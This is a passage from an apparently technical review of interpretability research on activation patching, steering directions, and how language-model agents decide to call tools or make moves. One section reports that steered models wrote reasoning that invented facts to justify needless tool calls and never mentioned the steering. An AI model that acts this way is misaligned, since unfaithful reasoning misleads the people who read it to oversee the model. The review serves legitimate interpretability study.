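One remedy is to choose the donor and recipient so that a successful patch gives an answer neither run would have given alone. Liang and colleagues did this by replacing the recipient's hidden state at the answer position with the donor's, which came from a different problem. The network then applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's current entity. For example, if the donor has reached Alice and the recipient's next relation is "employer", the result is Alice's employer. The copied state must therefore have carried the entity in a form the next step could use, rather than a finished answer.

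Researchers can also compare the full patch with smaller ones. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) does this for an agent that must write a command to move a file. In Qwen3-8B, patching the last token of the prompt changed only the probability of the command name, "mv", and accounted for 27% of the total effect. Patching the command's own tokens changed only the probability of the file name and accounted for the other 73%. Patches along two single directions connected with reporting the file's state had little effect on the command.

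### States the network never reaches

An edit can also produce a hidden state unlike any the network computes from real text, and later layers may then do things they never do in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common methods: patching along an average difference, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned subspaces. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other, even when the edits had the intended effect on behaviour.

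Some of these departures are harmless, because later layers do not respond to them, while others activate pathways that are idle in normal runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score other models' answers), tries to separate the two automatically. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation $a$ from normal ones,

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

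where $\mu$ is the average of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary in each direction. By default the library flags activations with $D$ above 2, and calls a flagged one "pernicious" if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the output.

Taken literally, this formula puts an ordinary hidden state with 2,560 numbers about 50 units from the average, because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. The cut-off should therefore be set using unedited states. A large effect in an unusual state is not necessarily spurious. The unreachable boards cannot have appeared in Othello-GPT's training games, yet the model still predicted the right legal moves for them.

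Checking how far an edit moves the hidden state will not catch every bad edit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a swap along one direction is never longer than the full difference between donor and recipient, so it can activate an idle pathway without leaving the normal scale of hidden states.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a tiny network that simply outputs its input. It turns the input $x$ into three numbers and then combines them:

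$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third carries the signal.

Suppose a recipient with input 1 has the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and a donor with input 5 has the hidden state (5, 0, 5). Their first numbers differ by 4. Swapping along the direction $(1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$ adds half of that difference to each of the recipient's first two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's, although the third number, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

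They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". To do this, it uses a signal about which name came first. They looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the answer as much as possible. They searched both the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) and the 3,072 hidden activations in that layer's MLP. The MLP maps these to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect anything downstream.

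The table gives the share of the original margin that each swap removed. This scale differs from normalised recovery because 100% means the two names are equally likely. The container example above would score 133%.

| Swapped part | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
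| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping a single direction within the MLP state removed almost half of the margin, although swapping the whole state did not reduce it. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a flexible enough search can find a direction that works even in an MLP that has learned nothing.

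Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-number network. When they remove the part of this direction that cannot affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5 and only 20% of the original effect remains, so the test would reject the correct direction. They also regard a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They object to a further experiment on factual recall because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, where a direction can succeed by forcing one particular answer.

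The objection to the test seems right, and removing the disconnected part of a direction should not settle the matter on its own. The flip rate is less decisive, since Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal and that three effects of this size together would change the answer. They also scored the name experiment on new names and sentence templates. The first row of the table is harder to reconcile with the reply. If the MLP normally passed later layers information about which name came first, swapping its whole state should have moved the answer towards the target, but it did not.

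Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream because every update at a token position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass an edit there. The direction they learned in the residual stream was close to the one that later attention heads respond to most (cosine similarity 0.78). But *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that this direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole residual stream. Part of that effect may come from training the direction to change the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids this by choosing subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, instead of optimizing for the effect of a patch.

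### Testing whether the network normally uses a subspace

Chen and colleagues designed a test of what they call native mediation, in which the network's own computation passes through the subspace. They first built pairs of transformers from known programs. The two networks in each pair behaved identically, but the later layers of one used an intermediate value while those of the other used a duplicate of it. Editing the original value produced the intended change in all 64 cases in the first network and in none of the 64 in the second.

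They then tested Qwen and Gemma models, using pairs of prompts that differ in one place and have different answers. They ran one prompt and swapped in the other's hidden state, either only within the subspace they had identified or only outside it. For three operations (retrieving a value, adding and comparing), swaps within the subspace switched the answer 89% to 99% of the time, while swaps outside it did so at most 0.6% of the time.

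This is good evidence against the idea that the usual signal lies mostly outside the subspace, but it does not fully exclude a dormant pathway, because the three-number network would pass the same test. Swapping everything except the misleading direction gives (3, −2, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1, the recipient's own answer. The third number now has the donor's value, but the swap also changes the dormant number to −2, which cancels the effect. In a linear network, swapping everything outside the subspace leaves the output unchanged whenever the subspace swap has the same effect as the whole swap.

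Transformers are not linear, so the cancellation is not guaranteed in them. The toy network may also be a poor counterexample, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its coordinates makes the misleading direction the faithful one. Even so, researchers should report the swap of the whole state alongside the two partial swaps, because the whole swap exposed the problem in GPT-2's MLP.

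### When an edit has no effect

An edit can fail even when the network uses the signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives three possible reasons: the donor's value may not fit the recipient's context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on many directions together. In the second network built by Chen and colleagues, the edit failed all 64 times because the network read the same value from a second copy that had not been edited. This was evidence only that the network did not use the edited copy at that location.

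It helps to try the same method on a signal that is known to work. Quirke added a direction for a known task to Qwen's hidden states, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800 on comparison prompts that left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same direction had no effect. A researcher who had tried only the explicit prompts might have concluded that the direction carried no signal.

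*STAGE* (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, by patching layer 16 in 100 examples with the hidden state for a different target object. The patch moved the robot's action towards the one intended for the new target in only 37% of cases. The paper describes this as a readable signal with weak transfer to the action, and rightly does not conclude that the part of the model that produces movements does not use the signal.

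## Reading and changing an agent's decision to call a tool

An edit like the one to OpenVLA is hard to score because a robot's movement can shift partway towards a new target. A tool call is easier to score because the model either makes it or doesn't. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a program that sends email. The model calls it by writing the tool's name and inputs in a set format. Many models open every call with a token they use for nothing else, so researchers can often score the decision from the first token of the response. The decision also has consequences, since a needless search wastes time and money and an email can't be taken back once the model has sent it.

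An agent can fail to call a tool it needs, or call the wrong one. Researchers have therefore looked for separate signals of whether the agent needs a tool, whether it will call one, and which one it will call.

### Predicting a call before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small models that write out their reasoning before they respond. They gave the models requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). For some requests one of the listed tools fits, and for others none does. They recorded whether each model called a tool, then trained linear probes to predict this from hidden states at various layers and points in the response.

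The probe's AUROC just before the first reasoning token was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. An AUROC of 0.90 means that the probe scores a request that led to a call above one that didn't nine times in ten. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early probe and the probe at the end of the reasoning made the same prediction more than 80% of the time.

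The early signal may reflect cues in the prompt rather than a decision. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, and in others the right tool is obvious. For example, one user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and one of the available tools searched for salons by city. The probe gave a 99.9% chance of a call, but anyone reading the prompt could also have predicted the call.

To test whether the signal affects the decision, they subtracted the average hidden state before no-call responses from the average before calls:

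$$v = \mu_{\text{call}} - \mu_{\text{no call}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ should induce calls, and subtracting it should suppress them. Each intervention was tested on 100 held-out examples per model and benchmark. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the highest strength.

| Model | Benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
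| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. A control direction of similar size, which separates true from false statements in a logic benchmark, flipped no decisions in any setting, so not every meaningful direction produces the effect.

The flips in the steering experiment show that the direction affects the model's decision. The paper's title, *Therefore I am. I Think*, suggests that the model decides first and reasons afterwards, but the experiment doesn't establish this order because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the share of induced calls for Qwen3-4B on When2Call fell from 62% to 29%, so much of the effect may pass through the written reasoning.

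*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) lists this experiment among several that decode a model's answer before it starts to reason, and treats early encoding as established. But early encoding may not occur in every task. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses between acting and abstaining, and found that its decision "crystallizes late" in the reasoning.

### How the written reasoning changes

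Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare each steered response with the original. On When2Call, the judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of them, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned a problem, such as a missing input, and then dismissed it.

In one example, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play songs, but when steered, it writes a justification for using the tool and sets the volume to 100.

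Suppressing tool calls produced hesitation more often. The judges agreed on 27 of these flips for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and attributed 18 to much longer deliberation. In the salon example, the steered model wrote nearly three times as much, questioned whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, and then asked the user for more information.

The steering caused these changes, but the reasoning never mentions it, so a person who read only the reasoning would get the wrong explanation. Part of the steering's effect may still have come through the reasoning text, since the model reads that text before it acts.

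### What one verb changes

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls a tool when told to "write" a function and answers in text when told to "discuss" it. They kept only the pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision, so their results cover fairly clear-cut cases.

Patching the hidden state at layer 24, at the last position of the prompt, from the "write" run into the "discuss" run produced a call in all 200 held-out pairs. A patch of the whole state so close to the output would be expected to work. Adding a single vector, the average difference between the two states over 300 other pairs, also produced a call in every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call in every "write" prompt.

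The vector also worked outside the coding prompts. Gong and colleagues adjusted only its length and applied it to requests for web searches, database queries and emails. It flipped all 100 decisions in each direction for each tool, while a random vector of the same length flipped none. In long telecom conversations with 16 to 43 tools, it induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text, but suppressed only 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors flipped at most 1.5% of decisions there.

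Further experiments suggest that "discuss" switches a call off, rather than "write" switching it on. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 0.85. A request to discuss the code lowered this to 0.004. Removing the instructions on how to format a call also brought it almost to zero, so those instructions create a strong default in favour of calling.

Gong and colleagues examined how this happens using transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for a hidden state. In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active for "discuss" and similar verbs contributed about twice as much to the difference between the prompts as features that were more active for "write". Silencing five of the 655,360 features raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts to 25.5%. Adding the "call" vector may therefore work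 largely by cancelling a signal against calling, which the flip rate alone could not have shown.

All seven models tested had a similar imbalance, but the vector transferred better in some than in others. In Granite-3.3-8B, it flipped only 43% of decisions about the new tools.

### A general direction, and what happens when it is held fixed

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) extracted their direction from a set-up with three tools: web search, a calculator and Python. They ranked questions by the probability that the model's first token would open a tool call, then took the difference between the average hidden states for the top and bottom 10% of each question type. Adding twice this vector raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%. The model still mostly chose suitable tools, sending 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems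 to the calculator and 90% of those on string and date problems to Python.

They then tested six tools that were not used in the extraction. For each tool, they also built a direction from that tool's own requests and rescaled it to the same length as the extracted one. They measured how much subtracting each direction lowered the log-probability of a call.

| Tool | General direction | Tool's own direction |
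|---|---|---|
| Translation | 25.3 | 18.4 |
| Weather | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| Unit conversion | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| Email | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| SQL (database queries) | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Stock prices | 23.9 | 16.6 |

These are natural logarithms, so a drop of 20 makes a call about 500 million times less likely. The general direction suppressed calls more than the tool's own direction did for every tool except SQL. This is good evidence that much of the signal is shared between tools. But the test covered only suppression, and it compared the two directions with each other rather than with a random one.

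Chen and colleagues also tried clamping, which works like a subspace swap but gives every request the same value along the direction instead of a donor's value. If the model's decision depended only on this value, clamping should control calls as well as steering does. The table shows call rates on 150 mixed questions, with the clamped value measured in standard deviations from the model's usual average.

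| Clamped to | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 below average | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 61% |
| 3 above average | 16% | 100% |
| No edit | 5% | 37% |

Clamping gave full control over Gemma but very little over Qwen. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's decision also depends on differences between requests, which clamping removes. Another possible explanation is that steering pushed further than clamping did. Adding twice the gap between the most and least call-prone questions probably moves a request well beyond three standard deviations. Clamping Qwen to more extreme values would help separate these explanations.

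Chen and colleagues also removed the direction from Gemma. Its search rate rose from 95% to 99% on questions about obscure subjects, and from 69% to 97% on questions about well-known ones. They conclude that the direction carries the signal separating known from unknown questions. This seems premature, because the gap between the two rates has to shrink once the model searches for nearly everything, whatever the direction carries.

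### Choosing between tools

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* studies the choice between tools by building one vector per tool. Each vector is the average of the hidden states at the last prompt token for two or three requests that should lead to that tool. To predict the tool for a new request, the researchers picked the one whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the request's hidden state. To steer from one tool to another, they added 0.7 times the difference between the two tool vectors.

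Suppose the weather tool's vector is (1, 4) and the email tool's is (5, 1). The difference is (4, −3). Adding 0.7 times this to a new weather request at (2, 4) gives (4.8, 1.9), which is much closer to the email vector.

The experiment used 15 tools, which makes 210 ordered pairs, and tested each pair on a request that had not been used to build the vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer made the model write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

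Steering worked less well on harder tests. It reached the target in 31–53% of trials with new requests for real APIs (interfaces to outside software). With 150 tools to choose from, the rate for three of the models fell to 20–25%.

Part of the shortfall arises because the prompt stops just before the tool's name, and an edit to the last layer at that point changes only the first token the model writes. Four of the tools have names that begin with "get", so such an edit can't switch the model between them. It can also switch a request for any other tool to at most one of the four. This leaves 165 reachable pairs, and the edit worked on 161 to 163 of them in the three best models.

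An edit at the last layer may therefore only raise the score of the target's first token. The researchers tested this with an output direction, built from the weights that turn the last hidden state into scores for each token. Near the last layer, this direction switched at least as many pairs as the tool vectors did. When the researchers removed the parts of the steering direction that lie along the tools' output directions, at most 2 of 210 switches succeeded.

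In the middle layers, by contrast, removing the same parts preserved 92% to 100% of the switches. At the layers where tool vectors had the largest advantage over the output direction, steering with them switched 51 to 140 of the 210 pairs, compared with 2 to 63 for the output direction. These ranges cover three models and several versions of the tool list. The 56% to 78% result therefore comes from the layer where switching is the weakest evidence of how the model chooses. The lower rates from the middle layers are better evidence that the tool vectors capture part of the choice itself.

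To test how much of the natural difference between two requests lies along these directions, the researchers also patched the full difference between their hidden states, then only the part along the steering direction. In layers where the full patch had a clear effect, patching only this part produced 30% to 84% of that effect. The network's own states therefore differ along the steering direction in a way that affects the tool call, but the rest of the difference affects it too.

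### Separating the choice from the topic

Reading the right tool from the hidden state is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the tool can often be predicted from the user's request alone. The researchers compared their predictions with those of a small text encoder that saw only the request, without the tool list. On BFCL, the encoder found the right tool for 81% of requests, while predictions from the various models' hidden states were right for 53% to 82%. On MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools per request, the encoder scored 75% and the three models' hidden states scored 43%, 72% and 77%.

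The gap between what hidden states reveal and what the model does is even clearer in the base version of Gemma 3 4B, before instruction training. Its hidden states indicated the right tool for 75% of BFCL requests, but the model wrote the correct call for only 3%.

To separate the request's topic from the model's choice, the researchers gave each MetaTool request twice, with the same ten tools in different orders. Sometimes the model changed its answer. It might choose "calendar" with one order and "reminders" with the other. A predictor that uses only the request and the set of tools has no information about the order, so over many such cases it should match the two answers equally often. A predictor that tracks the model's choice should match the answer from the current order more often.

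| Model (last layer) | Matches answer from current order | Matches answer from other order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 172 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 80 |

The researchers decided before running the test that a model would pass only if the first count was clearly higher than the second, including in cases where a preference for tools near the top of the list would have pointed to the other answer. Only Gemma passed. When they later moved the reading position to just after the opening of the answer, Qwen also passed at a middle layer, with 128 matches to 77. They chose this position after seeing the first results, so Qwen's result is weaker evidence.

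The request alone can't explain Gemma's result. But the result doesn't fully isolate a decision, because a new order could change how the model interprets the tools before it chooses between them. For the other two models, the original test gives no good reason to think that the hidden state predicts the choice rather than the topic.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined the need for a tool separately for each model. They had the model answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if any of the answers was wrong. They then gave four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

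The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B needed it but did not call it on 39.0%.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needs a tool and another to predict whether it calls one. Both worked well on arithmetic in most models, though need was harder to predict on the factual questions. In the late layers at the last token, the two probes' weights were almost at right angles. In the last layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their cosine similarity was −0.02 on arithmetic and 0.03 on factual questions. They call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model recognises that it needs a tool but fails to act on it.

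The angle between the probes adds less to this argument than it seems. The paper's counts for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic give a correlation of only about 0.22 between needing the calculator and calling it, so probes trained on these two labels would probably point in different directions anyway. The word "knowing" is also doubtful. Harder arithmetic problems have larger numbers or more steps, so the probe may be detecting their difficulty rather than the model's assessment of its own ability.

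Steering along the call probe's direction corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and dataset. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the need direction because, they argued, no output faithfully shows what a model believes about need. But they could have checked whether steering along it changed the call rate. A change would mean the need signal can influence calls. If a strong edit had no effect, that would support their claim that the two are disconnected.

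Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a similar mismatch in six models. Their probes predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, yet Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. They then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, such as one saying that the model could answer without a tool. On average this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The signal is useful, but the researchers supplied the link between the signal and the call, so the improvement is not evidence that the model uses the signal unaided.

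### What a high flip rate leaves unknown

These studies give good evidence that shifting a model's hidden states along certain directions can change whether it calls a tool and which one it names. The effect appears in several model families, and random or unrelated directions of similar size rarely reproduce it. The evidence that one direction works for many tools is also fairly strong.

The flip rate depends heavily on the strength of the edit. In a small test on Gemma 3 4B, adding half the difference between two tool vectors switched none of 20 pairs, while adding 0.7 of the difference switched 95%. The hidden state moves smoothly as the strength increases, but the model's output changes all at once. A flip rate of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the direction accounts for 95% of the decision, and a rate of zero may only mean the edit was too weak.

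A changed decision may also be a bad one. At high strengths, some of the calls that Chen and colleagues induced named tools that don't exist. Gong and colleagues did not check whether induced calls had valid inputs or completed the task. Steering Qwen3-4B to search more did raise its accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% to 56%. But in the tool-vector study, replacing models' choices with the tool read from the hidden state in 20 live airline tasks changed success rates by between −30 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

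All these edits concern the agent's choice of action, and the experiments score either the call itself or the final answer. To study how an agent keeps track of what its call changed in the world, researchers would need to compare hidden states from before and after the tool runs.

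## Choices of moves, bets and robot motions

A tool call is a single choice, but an agent in a puzzle has to make a series of moves that fit together, so researchers can check whether an edit changes its whole route or only its next move. Results for moves, bets and robot motions vary more than those for tool calls. Edits redirected one game-playing network in most of the levels tested, while edits to two language models and two robot models mostly failed to produce the intended behaviour.

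### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

The clearest success is in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studies an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player walks around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries its hidden state from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the puzzle works. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates these numbers three times before every move.

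Bush and colleagues trained linear probes for two concepts. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. Drawn on the board, the predictions tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues call the agent's plan.

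The probe for a square uses only that square's 32 numbers. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Probes that saw the raw board instead of the hidden state did far worse. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the extra updates made the decoded plan a better predictor of the agent's later moves.

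To test whether the plan controls the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To steer it onto the long route, at every step they added the probe's weights for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction to the hidden state at the first square of the long route, until the agent stepped onto it. In a second set of levels, they used the box probe in the same way to make the agent push a box along a longer path.

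An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used randomly initialised probes with weights of similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes, with 200 levels of each type.

| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
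| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random probes did surprisingly well on the agent's route. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so a few random vectors may have worked on many levels. Perhaps a large disturbance on the short route sometimes stops the agent from taking it. The box result at layer 3 is more convincing because random edits almost never worked there. A wrong-state edit, such as adding the weights for a different direction, would be a stronger control.

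The edit marked only the first square of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the agent's behaviour. This is better evidence of a working plan than a single changed move would be, since the agent still had to solve the level.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, put OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20b in a similar world. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. Before each move, it received the current grid and wrote out its reasoning.

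An agent can make a bad move because it is wrong about its situation, or because its move doesn't fit the information it has. To separate these cases, Okcu and colleagues first trained probes to predict the agent's location, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Together, the predictions give a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$. The researchers call this distribution the agent's belief.

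They then estimated how much the agent "values" each state. They fitted a function $g(s)$ to the model's own choices, so that moves into high-value states are the ones the model tends to make. The belief-action gap for a move $a$ is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the belief. The gap is the value that the agent gives up by not making the move that looks best given its belief.

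Suppose the belief assigns 80% probability to one square and 20% to another. Moving up leads to a state worth 4 from the first square and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Moving right leads to states worth 2 and 3, for an expected value of 2.2. An agent that moves right therefore has a gap of 1.2, while one that moves up has a gap of zero, even if it is really on the second square, where moving right would have been better.

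Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Meanwhile, the location probe's accuracy on states it had not seen in training fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring the model's moves into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The gap is a rough measure, though. On new states, the value function predicted only 29.2% of the model's immediate moves and 45.2% of its moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the function separately for the two conditions, so the gaps may not be on the same scale. The probe's lower accuracy may mean only that the last reasoning tokens carry less information about location, which the model can still get from the grid in its prompt.

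Three mistakes are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved into a wall, but when the researchers asked in a separate run whether the way was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. The model could therefore tell this from the same grid, but the question may have brought out information that it hadn't used when choosing the move.

### Editing hidden states and editing the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at many points and made the model choose a move. The average probability of its final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In a typical decision, the model's preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

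They trained a nonlinear probe to predict how settled the choice was from the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced choice (fewer if the reasoning was shorter). They measured this as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log 4}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities of the four moves, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The result is 0 if all four moves are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. The probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values. A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, so the hidden states add information, but a good part of the result could come from length.

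The researchers then edited the same 12 tokens to make the model choose a particular move.

| Edit | Model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Swapping a small subspace with a donor run | 0% |
| Swapping the whole hidden state of all 12 tokens | 20.8% |

The whole swap changed the move in 25.0% of pairs, and about five out of six of these changes were to the donor's move. A swap that only disrupted the choice would probably spread the changes more evenly over the other three moves. The hidden states in the window therefore seem to carry some information about which move to make. The single direction did no better than the random control.

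This is weaker evidence than it appears that a signal can be readable without controlling the model's choice, because the probe measures how settled the choice is, while the edits were meant to change which move the model chooses. A closer test would be to edit the signal for how settled the choice is and check whether the four probabilities become more or less even.

Changing the written reasoning worked much better. In 396 cases, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning, and gave the prompt's original move 0.13 to 0.17. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning produced the intended move in just 1.0% of cases.

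Adding a single sentence that called the model's second-choice move correct could also change its choice. The model always switched to that move when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

The text edits had large advantages over the edits to hidden states. The added sentence named a move just before the model had to choose one. The transplants replaced all the reasoning up to the cut, while the hidden-state edits covered at most 12 tokens, compared with a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning for a full decision. After a swap, the model could still draw on earlier, unedited reasoning. Text also affects the model only through its hidden states, so a broad enough edit to them must be able to redirect the choice, but the experiment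 shows that these small edits weren't enough.

### A readable signal and an unchanged bet

People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and fewer after a loss they have settled. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models show this effect and whether a hidden-state signal that distinguishes paper from settled outcomes controls their bets.

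One experiment on Gemma 3 4B used 756 pairs of prompts, each matching a prompt whose outcome was settled with one whose outcome was open. Subtracting the average layer-18 hidden state of the open prompts from that of the settled prompts gave a "settled" direction. In 756 held-out pairs, the settled prompt lay further along this direction 91.1% of the time. In 324 pairs that asked the model for a bet or an investment choice, it did so 80.6% of the time, and the average difference between the two prompts along the direction was a third as large.

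They then added the direction at the last token position while Gemma responded to 648 of these prompts. The model had to give a bet from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Pushing towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change in both the bet and the risk preference was zero at every strength.

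Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation is that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but doesn't affect the choice of numbers. They argue that if the edit had simply been too weak, opposite edits would still have moved the bets in opposite directions. This doesn't follow, because a weak edit could leave most bets unchanged in both directions, as happened here, and noise could account for the small differences in the averages.

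The study also included a positive control, in which Gemma labeled each outcome as "realized" or "paper" while being steered. Steering raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8% in one direction and lowered it to 12.0% in the other. The effect was small, and Gemma was only 52% accurate at the task without steering. The control also used a slightly different steering vector, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. It doesn't establish that the steering was strong enough to test the bets.

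Another possibility is that Gemma's bets depend very little on whether an outcome is settled. Before controlling for prompt features such as topic and the amount of money, bets were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the signal. After controlling for them, the difference was 5 francs and no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in the signal and the change in the bet was only 0.07. If changing the outcome in the prompt barely affects the bet, even a perfect edit to the signal would have little effect on it.

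The steered runs also had many formatting errors. At the only negative steering strength, 222 of the 648 responses did not give exactly two numbers. Walsh and Barkett repeated the analysis using only correctly formatted responses and again found small average changes and medians of zero.

### Robot motions that barely follow the instruction

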